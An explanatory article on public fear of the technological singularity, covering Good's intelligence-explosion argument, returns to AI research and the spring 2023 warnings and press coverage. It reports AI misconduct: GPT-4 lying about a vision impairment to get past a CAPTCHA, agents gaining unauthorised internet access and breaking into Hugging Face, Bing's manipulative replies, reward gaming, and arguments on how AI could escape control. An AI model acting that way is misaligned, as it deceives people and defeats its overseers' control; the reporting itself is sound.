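# Public fear of the technological singularity in 2023 and earlier fears of machine intelligence

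## What is the technological singularity, and how could AI run away?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, usually artificial intelligence (AI) that improves itself, advances beyond human prediction or control. For decades, mostly mathematicians, science-fiction writers and a small group of AI researchers discussed the idea. In spring 2023, after OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT and then the more capable model GPT-4, the idea reached front pages, opinion polls and a United States Senate hearing. Fears of thinking machines are much older, and people worried about robots in the 1920s and about "electronic brains" after the Second World War.

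Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do any intellectual task a person can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggests a yardstick for it: a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. A person can expect AGI without expecting superintelligence, and superintelligence without expecting disaster, so someone's opinion about one is weak evidence of their opinion about another.

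### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" covers at least three different claims, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separated in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the research group that supports his work. The intelligence explosion, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, is the claim that once a machine can design better machines, a rapid chain of improvement will follow. The event horizon, which Yudkowsky credits to the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the claim that nobody can predict what a mind smarter than any human will do, just as a weaker chess player cannot predict the moves of the computer Deep Blue. Accelerating change, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil argues for, is the claim that technological progress speeds itself up, along curves smooth enough to forecast when AI will arrive.

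These claims support one another in their mild forms, but Yudkowsky points out that their strong forms conflict. Someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099 is predicting a world full of superhuman minds, which nobody can do if the event-horizon claim is true. The forecaster also assumes that computing power will keep growing at its old pace after those minds take over the research, whereas an intelligence explosion would make it grow faster.

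People still mix the meanings. In August 2026 Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and reported that Elon Musk had been making the same argument since January. According to the same article, humans still choose the research goals and check the results, and no company has an AI that repeatedly builds better successors with minimal guidance. Altman's remark may be fair as a description of accelerating change, but it looks premature as a claim about an intelligence explosion.

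### Good's argument

The fear that AI could run away is based mainly on the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. The argument has the following steps.

1. People will build such a machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine will be better at it than people are.
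3. People designed the machine, so anything beyond the best that people can design is also better than the machine itself. It can therefore design its own superior.
4. That successor is a better designer still and can do the same again, and so on down the line.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 2 follows almost from the definition. Step 1 is an empirical bet, and Chalmers supports it with, among other things, an argument from evolution: a blind process produced human intelligence, so engineers who can plan ahead ought to manage it too. (He was not in a hurry. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.)

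The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Good left largely implicit. Chalmers calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also shows how this could fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might yield only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Machines would keep improving machines, but the combined gain would never reach 22%, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

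Chalmers's conclusion holds only in the absence of what he calls defeaters, which include disasters, a lack of interest and deliberate prevention, so his argument does not show that an intelligence explosion would be impossible to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the improvement loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers, provided that each round adds to the capacity for the next. The loop therefore does not require a single program that rewrites its own code, the picture familiar from films.

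### A worked example

Suppose the first redesign takes 24 months and produces a machine that works twice as fast as its designers. The next redesign then takes 12 months, the one after that 6, and the one after that 3. The sum 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 48, so in theory an endless series of redesigns would finish within four years. Chalmers uses much the same numbers and traces the underlying argument about processor speed to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. The table shows the months elapsed at the end of each redesign for this case and two others.

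| Redesign | Each takes half as long as the last | Each takes the same time | Each takes 50% longer than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 36 | 48 | 60 |
| 3 | 42 | 72 | 114 |
| 4 | 45 | 96 | 195 |
| 5 | 46.5 | 120 | 316.5 |

If each redesign brings the same percentage gain and takes the same time, the result is ordinary exponential growth, like compound interest, which can be fast but is not an explosion. If each redesign takes longer than the last, progress slows. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask how much the rate of discovery rises when the level of technology rises by 1%, with no extra people or computers. If the rate rises by more than 1%, progress accelerates; if by exactly 1%, growth stays exponential; if by less, growth dies out. For this reason, they reject the word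 "unquestionably" in Good's prediction that an explosion would follow. Computers have long helped to design better chips without causing an explosion. The dispute is about whether the returns to such help diminish.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth cannot reach infinity by a fixed date unless the time per redesign shrinks rapidly towards zero, no matter how large the gains are. Intervals of 24, 12, 8 and 6 months (24 divided by one, two, three and four) would keep shrinking if the pattern continued, but not fast enough. The first ten redesigns would take about 70 months, the first hundred about 125 and the first thousand about 180, and the total time would grow without limit. Growth of this kind would still be faster than any exponential. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The model must break down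 at the mathematical singularity, possibly after AI has become many orders of magnitude more capable.

### Would returns diminish?

The main objection is that the need for new ideas, hardware and experiments will slow AI's improvement. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping progress constant has required far more research labour over time. More hardware may also improve intelligence less than one would expect. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad notes that the number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential gains in hardware brought only linear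 gains in performance. A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) suggests that machine design may resemble chess in this respect. If the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly.

These comparisons are suggestive but not decisive. They mostly measure the effect of extra computing power, while an intelligence explosion would also draw on better software and cleverer designers. The conclusion also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that an argument that succeeds on one measure will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

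Experiments are a harder limit on the speed of improvement, because some of them can't be rushed. Training a leading AI model can take three months or more. If each redesign takes at least three months, the halving series becomes 24, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3… months, and after 45 months the supposed explosion settles into four redesigns a year.

Those who take an explosion seriously reply that other industries had to recruit more scientists as ideas grew scarce, whereas AI could supply its own. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs. They cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the "returns to research effort", a quantity that exceeds 1 when growth in machine labour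 outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. At those values, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. That calculation assumes that the returns hold up and that no other bottleneck appears, which is a lot to assume, and Chan and colleagues admit that the data are limited and the models stylised. (Their group includes staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies at issue, as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.)

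A weak software loop would not rule out runaway AI. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes two slower loops, in chip technology and chip production, that could add to the acceleration. Even a short acceleration could matter. Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits of intelligence, so a process that stalled well short of those limits could still leave people far behind.

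As of September 2026, the evidence suggests that AI is speeding up its own development, but not enough for the feedback loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would accelerate by itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of model abilities, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Since early 2025, each point has raised it by roughly 9%, an estimate that relies on productivity gains reported by Anthropic staff, which are very likely too high. They stress that the estimate is rough, add that the gain per point has been rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

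### From explosion to loss of control

An intelligence explosion would not in itself be a catastrophe. Good believed that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers tend to omit this condition, as the filmmaker James Barrat observes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

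The press uses "runaway AI" loosely to mean AI that improves or acts beyond its makers' control, though either can happen without the other. Chan and colleagues explain how runaway improvement could lead to runaway action. As people hand more of the research over to AI, they lose the opportunity and expertise to notice faults. A system with aims its makers never intended could then corrupt the design of its successors or break out of the computers that contain it. But AI can also escape its limits without runaway improvement. In 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

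### How to tell whether the public is afraid

A wave of fear is a period in which press attention to machine intelligence and expressed worry about it both rise. Both signs are necessary because newspapers can cover robots heavily while readers are merely amused, and people can worry for years without press coverage. The term "technopanic" is narrower and means public alarm about a new technology that an observer judges out of proportion to the evidence. Calling an episode a technopanic therefore means judging the danger as well as the fear.

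Polls come closest to measuring worry, but their results depend heavily on who answers. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses, so that everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. Members of an opt-in panel volunteer, often for a small payment, and the pollster weights their answers so that the panel matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, and people who volunteer for online surveys may well feel differently about technology from people who don't.

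The usual margin of error also assumes random selection. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents and a share of 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points either way. The difference between two such polls has a margin of about 4.4 points, so an apparent rise in worry from 46% to 49% may be only sampling error.

The margin of error covers only chance variation in who was sampled, and the wording of a question can matter more. Asking people whether they agree that AI threatens humanity suggests the idea to them, and some respondents will agree with almost any statement. If asked an open question about what worries them most, they may hardly mention AI. "Concerned" is also milder than "afraid", and people who say that AI *could* end civilisation may not think that it probably will. Polls are therefore most useful when the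 same pollster repeats the same question over time. Even then, they show little about how often people worry about AI or whether the worry changes what they do. They can't measure the earliest fears, because national sample polling began only in the 1930s.

Press studies go further back in time. Researchers count articles on a subject, or sort them by tone and theme, and can date a surge of attention to the week. The counts depend on the search terms ("singularity" also turns up articles about black holes) and on which newspapers an archive holds. Press studies show what editors chose to print, but not whether readers believed it or read past the headline.

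Statements by prominent people have exact dates and authors, so they are good evidence of which ideas were circulating at a given time. They are poor evidence of public opinion, because scientists, executives and politicians are not a cross-section of the population, and some of them have money or a reputation at stake. The same is true of an open letter with thousands of signatures, since it doesn't show how many people read it and declined to sign.

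## What happened in spring 2023 to alarm people?

In spring 2023, most of the public warnings came from prominent people: a newspaper columnist, the signatories of two open letters, a scientist who had just left Google and a chief executive answering questions in the Senate. Some feared loss of control, in which AI pursues aims its makers never intended and nobody can stop it. Others feared misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example in war. Lost jobs and disinformation were also frequent concerns. ChatGPT could already write disinformation, but taking control away from people would require AI far more capable than anything on sale in 2023.

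### ChatGPT and Bing

OpenAI released ChatGPT free online on 30 November 2022. More than 100 million people had signed up by the following spring, when the science journalist Matthew Hutson gave an interview for WhoWhatWhy's *Are We Creating the Species That Will Replace Us*. Hutson explained that a model like ChatGPT learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word. It therefore produces plausible sentences, with no separate check on whether they are true. He added that OpenAI's staff could not foresee what users would get the chatbot to do. The public had watched earlier AI milestones, such as computer victories at chess and Go, but anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT.

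On 7 February 2023 Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, presented a version of its search engine Bing with a built-in chatbot. The business magazine Fortune (2023) reported that one early reply gave the year as 2022 and told testers who disagreed to change their attitude. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent two hours talking with the chatbot, and the newspaper published the whole transcript. Roose asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people hide. The chatbot's replies included a wish to be free and alive, and later a declaration of love for Roose and a claim that his wife did not love him.

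Roose's column soon appeared abroad, including in The Irish Times as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it* (2023). He wrote that he had trouble sleeping after the test. He no longer thought factual errors were the main problem with such models, and worried instead that they would learn to persuade people to do harm, and perhaps eventually carry out dangerous acts of their own. He admitted that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot beyond its normal use.

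A text predictor asked about its hidden desires may plausibly answer as machines do in science fiction, so the transcript is poor evidence that Bing wanted anything. It is better evidence that Microsoft had released a product without knowing how it would behave. Microsoft more or less conceded this. TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days* reported the company's finding that chats of 15 or more questions could become repetitive or drift from the intended tone, although 71% of users had given the AI's answers a thumbs up. Microsoft soon limited each conversation to five questions. By 18 February, Mollman (2023) was describing Microsoft and OpenAI as racing to reassure the public.

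### GPT-4 and the pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. The company's technical report placed the model around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%. Later analysts thought the higher figure too generous. OpenAI also described a test by an outside group, the Alignment Research Center. With some help from the testers, GPT-4 messaged a worker on an odd-job website to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs out of websites. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. The story is alarming, but the testers found overall that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself, gathering resources or avoiding shutdown on its own.

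On 22 March, a team at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of AGI. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually known as the pause letter, is dated the same day. The institute's founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn. News coverage of the letter began on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories.

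The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately halt "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The halt was to cover all the main developers and be open to outside checks. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content and legal liability for harm. They did not ask for an end to AI research. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people could keep using systems already on the market.

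The letter gave some of its reasons as four questions, which cover most of the fears of that spring. Should people let machines flood the media with propaganda? Should they automate all jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should they build nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace them? Should they risk losing control of civilisation? The signatories argued that unelected technology leaders had no right to make such decisions. Yet those leaders were running an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control". The main text does not contain the words "singularity" or "extinction".

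The letter cited a dozen books and papers on the risks of AI, mostly by authors outside Microsoft and OpenAI. But to support its claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", it cited Microsoft's *Sparks* paper and OpenAI's technical report. Both companies had an interest in describing GPT-4 as impressive, so their accounts are weaker evidence than independent tests would have been. The letter also quoted OpenAI's statement that developers might at some point need to get independent review, and agree to limit the growth of computing power, before training future systems. The signatories replied, "That point is now", which was clever rhetoric because OpenAI could hardly reject its own principle.

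The Future of Life Institute used its newsletter to invite more than 25,000 subscribers to sign an open letter. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari had already signed it. Elon Musk also signed. Bengio's signature was especially important because he had helped to invent the methods behind the new systems. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, dates his signature to 29 March. The number of signatures passed 27,000 by early May and later reached 31,810. Anyone could add a name online, and some early signatures were false. One was in the name of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who promptly denied having signed.

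The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter, and no laboratory announced a pause. But in April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training a successor called GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI may have done roughly what the letter asked without agreeing to it. Several leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, made a milder appeal for collaboration on both the promise and the risks of AI.

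### Yudkowsky's article and Italy's block

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, so he did not sign it. On 29 March TIME published his reply, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would die.

1. Nobody knows how to make an AI care about human beings.
2. An AI that does not care about people would have no reason to spare them, and could use the atoms in their bodies for something else.
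3. People would lose a conflict with a mind much more intelligent than their own.
4. Researchers usually learn from failed attempts, but nobody would survive this failure to learn from it.

Much depends on step 4. If weaker systems fail in similar but survivable ways, researchers can practise on them and apply what they learn to the first attempt at superintelligence. Yudkowsky believed that these lessons might not carry over to a system strong enough to kill everyone. Nobody could test that belief directly in 2023, which helps to explain why equally well-informed people gave such different estimates of the danger.

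He wanted a worldwide moratorium with no end date, the closure of all large computing clusters used for training AI, and a willingness to destroy illegal data centres by airstrike. Within days of the article's publication in a magazine, a reporter asked about it at a White House press briefing, as a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noted with some amazement. Another reader there was appalled that a leading figure in their community wanted governments to commit to military strikes, even against nuclear powers.

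On 31 March, two days after Yudkowsky's article and in the same week as the pause letter, Italy's data protection authority announced a temporary order against ChatGPT. It cited a leak of users' data, the lack of a legal basis for collecting so much personal data, inaccurate information about individuals and the absence of age checks, although the timing could make the order look like a government response to runaway AI. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it on 28 April, after changing its privacy notices and controls.

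### Hinton leaves Google

In an interview published on 1 May, Geoffrey Hinton told the New York Times that he had left Google. Hinton, then 75, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, and had helped develop back-propagation, which lets such networks learn from their errors. He now partly regretted that work. Fortune (2023) reported that he could not see how anyone would "prevent the bad actors from using it for bad things", and that he consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

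Hinton tweeted the same day that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had "acted very responsibly". The tweet, quoted in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), rejected many people's view that he had left in protest against the company. His age was another reason he left.

Hamilton (2023), in *'Godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter than humans*, explained what had changed Hinton's mind. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its neurons. Hinton estimated that the model behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and one trillion, at most a hundredth as many, yet he thought GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that the machines might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4 had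 learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its store of facts does not show that it learned efficiently. Hinton answered that models like GPT-4, once trained, could learn new things very quickly.

Two days after the New York Times interview, at a conference held by MIT Technology Review, Hinton described another advantage of digital minds. Many copies of one model can run on different computers, and whatever one copy learns, all the others can know at once, whereas people have to teach one another slowly. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton then explained how greater intelligence could lead to loss of control. Sooner or later, he argued, someone will let AI systems set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a larger goal. Control over resources and people helps with almost any goal, so an AI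 would tend to seek more of it. Confining such a system to a computer might not help, because it could persuade people to act on its behalf. This argument does not assume that the AI hates people or has any feelings.

Hinton also feared election misinformation and robot soldiers, and suggested an agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention to ban AI weapons. He offered no comparable plan for keeping AI under human control. He thought it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect it, since Google had to compete with Microsoft and the United States with China. His one hope was that rivals would cooperate to prevent an AI takeover because it would be bad for all of them.

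Reports differed on how advanced he thought AI already was. Hamilton's article reports that he concluded AI might already be outsmarting people. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*, he told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, as far as he could tell, but "soon may be". The BBC remark is the safer guide to his view because it quotes him directly on the question.

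### The Senate hearing and the extinction statement

On 16 May Sam Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written and software had spoken in a clone of his voice. He later quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs. Marcus then said that unemployment was probably not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not yet told the senators what his worst fear was.

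Pressed on this, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He was more specific about disinformation, and worried that AI could persuade voters one conversation at a time. He proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and test, among other things, whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Runaway AI came up in the hearing as part of this proposed testing, but the senators spent far more time on elections, copyright and jobs.

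Altman was more direct about extinction two weeks later. On 30 May he signed the extinction statement, which was only 22 words long. Its signatories declared that the world should make it a priority to reduce the danger of AI wiping out humanity, and they put that danger in the same class as nuclear war and pandemics. Zahn (2023), in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, counted 350 signatories. They included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton and Bengio, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center, a nonprofit in San Francisco, had confirmed each signature by email or in person. It noted that no leaders of Meta had signed.

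Unlike the pause letter, the extinction statement contained no request, deadline or account of how extinction would happen. This made it easier for people who disagreed about remedies to sign, including Hinton and Altman, who had not signed the earlier letter. The signatures are also weak evidence of how likely the signatories thought extinction was, because someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both think it deserved priority.

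In a separate short preamble, the organisers wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to "open up discussion" (quoted in DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Australia's public broadcaster that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). He compared the moment to the conversations of nuclear scientists before the atomic bomb. The routes to disaster he listed for another broadcaster included using AI to make biological weapons (Bova, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, 2023), so the risk of extinction covered misuse by people as well as loss of control.

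The warning also came from the heads of companies still building the technology. In *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), published the same day, the Los Angeles Times asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

### The word "singularity" returns to the news

None of these warnings relied on the word "singularity", but general newspapers and magazines soon brought it back. In May the New Yorker published Hutson's "Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?", on whether anyone could prevent a singularity. The article dealt mainly with loss of control, and Hutson described how an AI could follow its instructions to the letter and still do harm. In one example, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle around collecting points instead of finishing the race. Another was the well-known thought experiment of a machine that turns people into paperclips because its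 owner asked for as many paperclips as possible.

In the WhoWhatWhy interview, Hutson connected this problem to self-improvement. He said researchers already used AI to search for better AI designs, and a system as good as people at programming might set off an intelligence explosion. More intelligence would make the problem worse, because a cleverer system is better at finding loopholes in its instructions. Hutson did not claim that any of this was certain, and thought it possible that nobody would ever build AGI. He considered prevention technically easy but socially almost impossible, because everyone would have to stop using computers. He also quoted a sceptic, the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that people worried too much. In *Can We Stop Runaway AI* (2023), Hanson doubted that an AI could "push a button and destroy the universe".

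David Streitfeld's article in the New York Times on 11 June, "Silicon Valley Confronts the Idea That the 'Singularity' Is Here", was more about belief and money. Sánchez (2023), in a Spanish summary for Mexico's national university, reports that Streitfeld presented the singularity as an old Silicon Valley hope that chatbots had revived. The hope was that computers would begin to think, or would merge with people, as Ray Kurzweil had long predicted. Among industry leaders, Sundar Pichai of Google and Bill Gates were enthusiastic, while Altman and Musk expected great wealth but also saw some chance that AI would destroy humanity. Critics saw the idea as an attempt to build a religion around technology.

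Streitfeld also pointed out that the excitement came just after a bad financial year for Silicon Valley, and that the profits would go mostly to people who were already rich. He suggested that the promised singularity might turn out to be only a drastic cut in jobs at American companies. So he and Hutson used "singularity" to describe quite different worries.

The news site Axios rated the threat "minimal" in *The singularity is here, again* and gave several reasons. One was that experts who could not say where AI would be next month could hardly predict a singularity. That is a fair objection to anyone who names a date, but the same ignorance makes it hard to rule out an early singularity. Another was that a singularity might need quantum computers or nuclear fusion, though Good's argument requires neither. The most practical reason was that angry people or a rival army would attack a machine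 that seemed to be taking over.

On 20 May, Willison (2023) quoted Donald Knuth, a widely respected computer scientist, on the novelists who had written for decades about life after a singularity. As far as Knuth knew, none had imagined the stage before it, when millions of people could chat at almost no cost with machines that were "0.01% intelligent". He preferred to leave research on such machines to others.

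### Researchers who thought AGI was far away

LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was the best-known researcher to disagree with them. In April he and Andrew Ng, a former head of Google's deep-learning research group, argued against the proposed pause in a public discussion. LeCun was willing to let governments regulate products but thought that holding back research would be a mistake. He argued that systems trained on text alone lacked a basic understanding of the physical world and could not really plan. When the extinction statement appeared, he replied that superhuman AI did not exist, and that discussing how to make it safe was premature until someone had a design for AI as intelligent as a dog.

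Hinton and LeCun disagreed mainly about what GPT-4's fluency showed. Hinton saw signs of a learning method that might surpass the brain's. LeCun attributed the fluency to vast amounts of text, which left out most of what a young animal learns about the world. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the BBC that current AI was nowhere near capable enough to cause the feared disasters, and that talk of them distracted from harms that were already happening. Some researchers cited in the pause letter made much the same complaint.

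In April Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford challenged a more technical reason for alarm. The pause letter had warned of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The Stanford group argued that many of these jumps came from how the models were scored. For example, a model might earn a point only if it gets all five digits of a sum right. If its errors are independent, it solves 3% of the sums when it gets each digit right 50% of the time, 17% at 70%, and 59% at 90%. The score seems to jump even though accuracy per digit has risen steadily.

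This argument makes AI's progress look more predictable, which weakens one reason for fear. The abilities are still just as real, because a user who needs a correct sum needs every digit to be right.

Some people who doubted claims about AGI still supported a pause. Gary Marcus had argued for years that language models were unreliable and far from general intelligence, but he signed the pause letter. He thought a mediocre system could do serious harm if it was widely used and nobody could control its output.

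## How did newspapers report the danger?

Newspapers had written about AI for decades before ChatGPT, so whether they turned alarmist in 2023 depends on their earlier tone. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) covers the longest period, tracking the New York Times from 1986 to 2016. It found that coverage was mostly hopeful and that the fear of losing control of AI was rare but growing.

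### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz collected more than three million articles and kept every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", over 8,000 in all. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to assess them. Three workers separately rated each paragraph's relevance to AI and its optimism on five-point scales, and chose from a list any hopes and fears it expressed. The list included loss of control as a fear, and the singularity as both a hope (people might become immortal) and a fear (machines might replace or kill them).

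The workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph was related to AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. The researchers therefore had to decide how many of the three workers had to tick a fear for it to count. To do this, they checked every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked for one of the fears, military uses of AI.

| Ticks required | Share of counted paragraphs that really expressed the fear | Share of genuine paragraphs kept |
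|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 59% |
| 3 | 100% | 18% |

Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if at least one of the three workers ticked it. A stricter rule would have removed the false alarms, but also at least 41% of the genuine cases, and some fears were already rare in the data. The 100% in the first row follows from the method, because nobody checked the paragraphs that all three workers left unticked. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years. If false alarms were as common there as for military uses, more than 40 of those mentions would be mistakes.

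AI coverage fell to a low in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Over the whole period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Yet the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled after the 1980s, and worry about jobs also increased sharply. Both can be true because a newspaper can print many hopeful articles about medicine while the subjects of its pessimistic articles change. But 231 mentions amount to fewer than eight a year, so a handful of articles could change the figure for any one year, and the direction of the trend is more reliable than its size.

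The trend in the New York Times might have reflected its editors' growing interest in the subject. To test this, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Concern about loss of control became more common there too. Reddit's users were not representative of the public, but the newspaper's editors did not choose what they posted.

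### Headlines before and after ChatGPT

In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) counted headlines about AI in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. They looked at ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain, France and Germany. The number of headlines rose more than fivefold, from 273 to 1,409. The papers ran 446 in May 2023, about ten times as many as in the previous November.

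Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones both before and after the release, but the average positive sentiment of headlines fell by 26.46% and the average negative sentiment rose by 58.84%. These averages don't reflect the growth in the number of headlines.

Sanguinetti and Palomo had little trust in such scores. They thought even a person would hesitate to call a headline about using AI to detect breast cancer in the poorest women positive or negative. They instead measured what they call AI anxiety, the unsettled feeling a text conveys when it presents AI as a kind of alien that is autonomous, opaque and independent of people. By this definition, an over-excited headline can convey as much anxiety as a gloomy one. They built their index in four steps.

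1. Software recorded features of each headline that earlier research had linked to anxiety or clickbait. They included whether AI was the grammatical subject, whether it did something human, how easy the headline was to read, and whether it used pronouns or referred to the future. Naming particular people, places or organisations counted as a sign of less anxiety.
2. The language model GPT-4o answered four yes-or-no questions about each headline. Did it present AI as able to dehumanise people, to escape human control, to make people obsolete, or to serve harmful purposes such as killing, disinformation and theft?
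3. The researchers discarded five features that fitted poorly with the others and put the remaining nine on a common scale.
4. They applied principal component analysis, a technique that condenses features which tend to vary together into a few combined scores. They added three such scores and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 10.

The resulting index measures something different from fear in the ordinary sense. For example, it might well rate the invented headline "Will AI plan your next holiday?" as more anxious than another invented one, "Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google and warns of AI's dangers", although only the second mentions a danger. The first has AI doing something human, refers to the future, and contains a pronoun and no names, while the second has a human subject and two names. The nine features are also rather weakly related to one another. Their reliability score was 0.587,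 where 1 would be perfect and researchers commonly want at least 0.7. Questions about escape and misuse both feed into the index, so it can rise without more talk of runaway AI.

On this measure, anxiety rose by 10.59% across the ten papers. It rose by 61.41% in the regional papers and fell by 6.82% in the national ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newspapers which suddenly took up the subject lacked the expertise to cover it soberly. The Münchner Merkur, for example, published 37.6 times as many AI headlines after the release as before.

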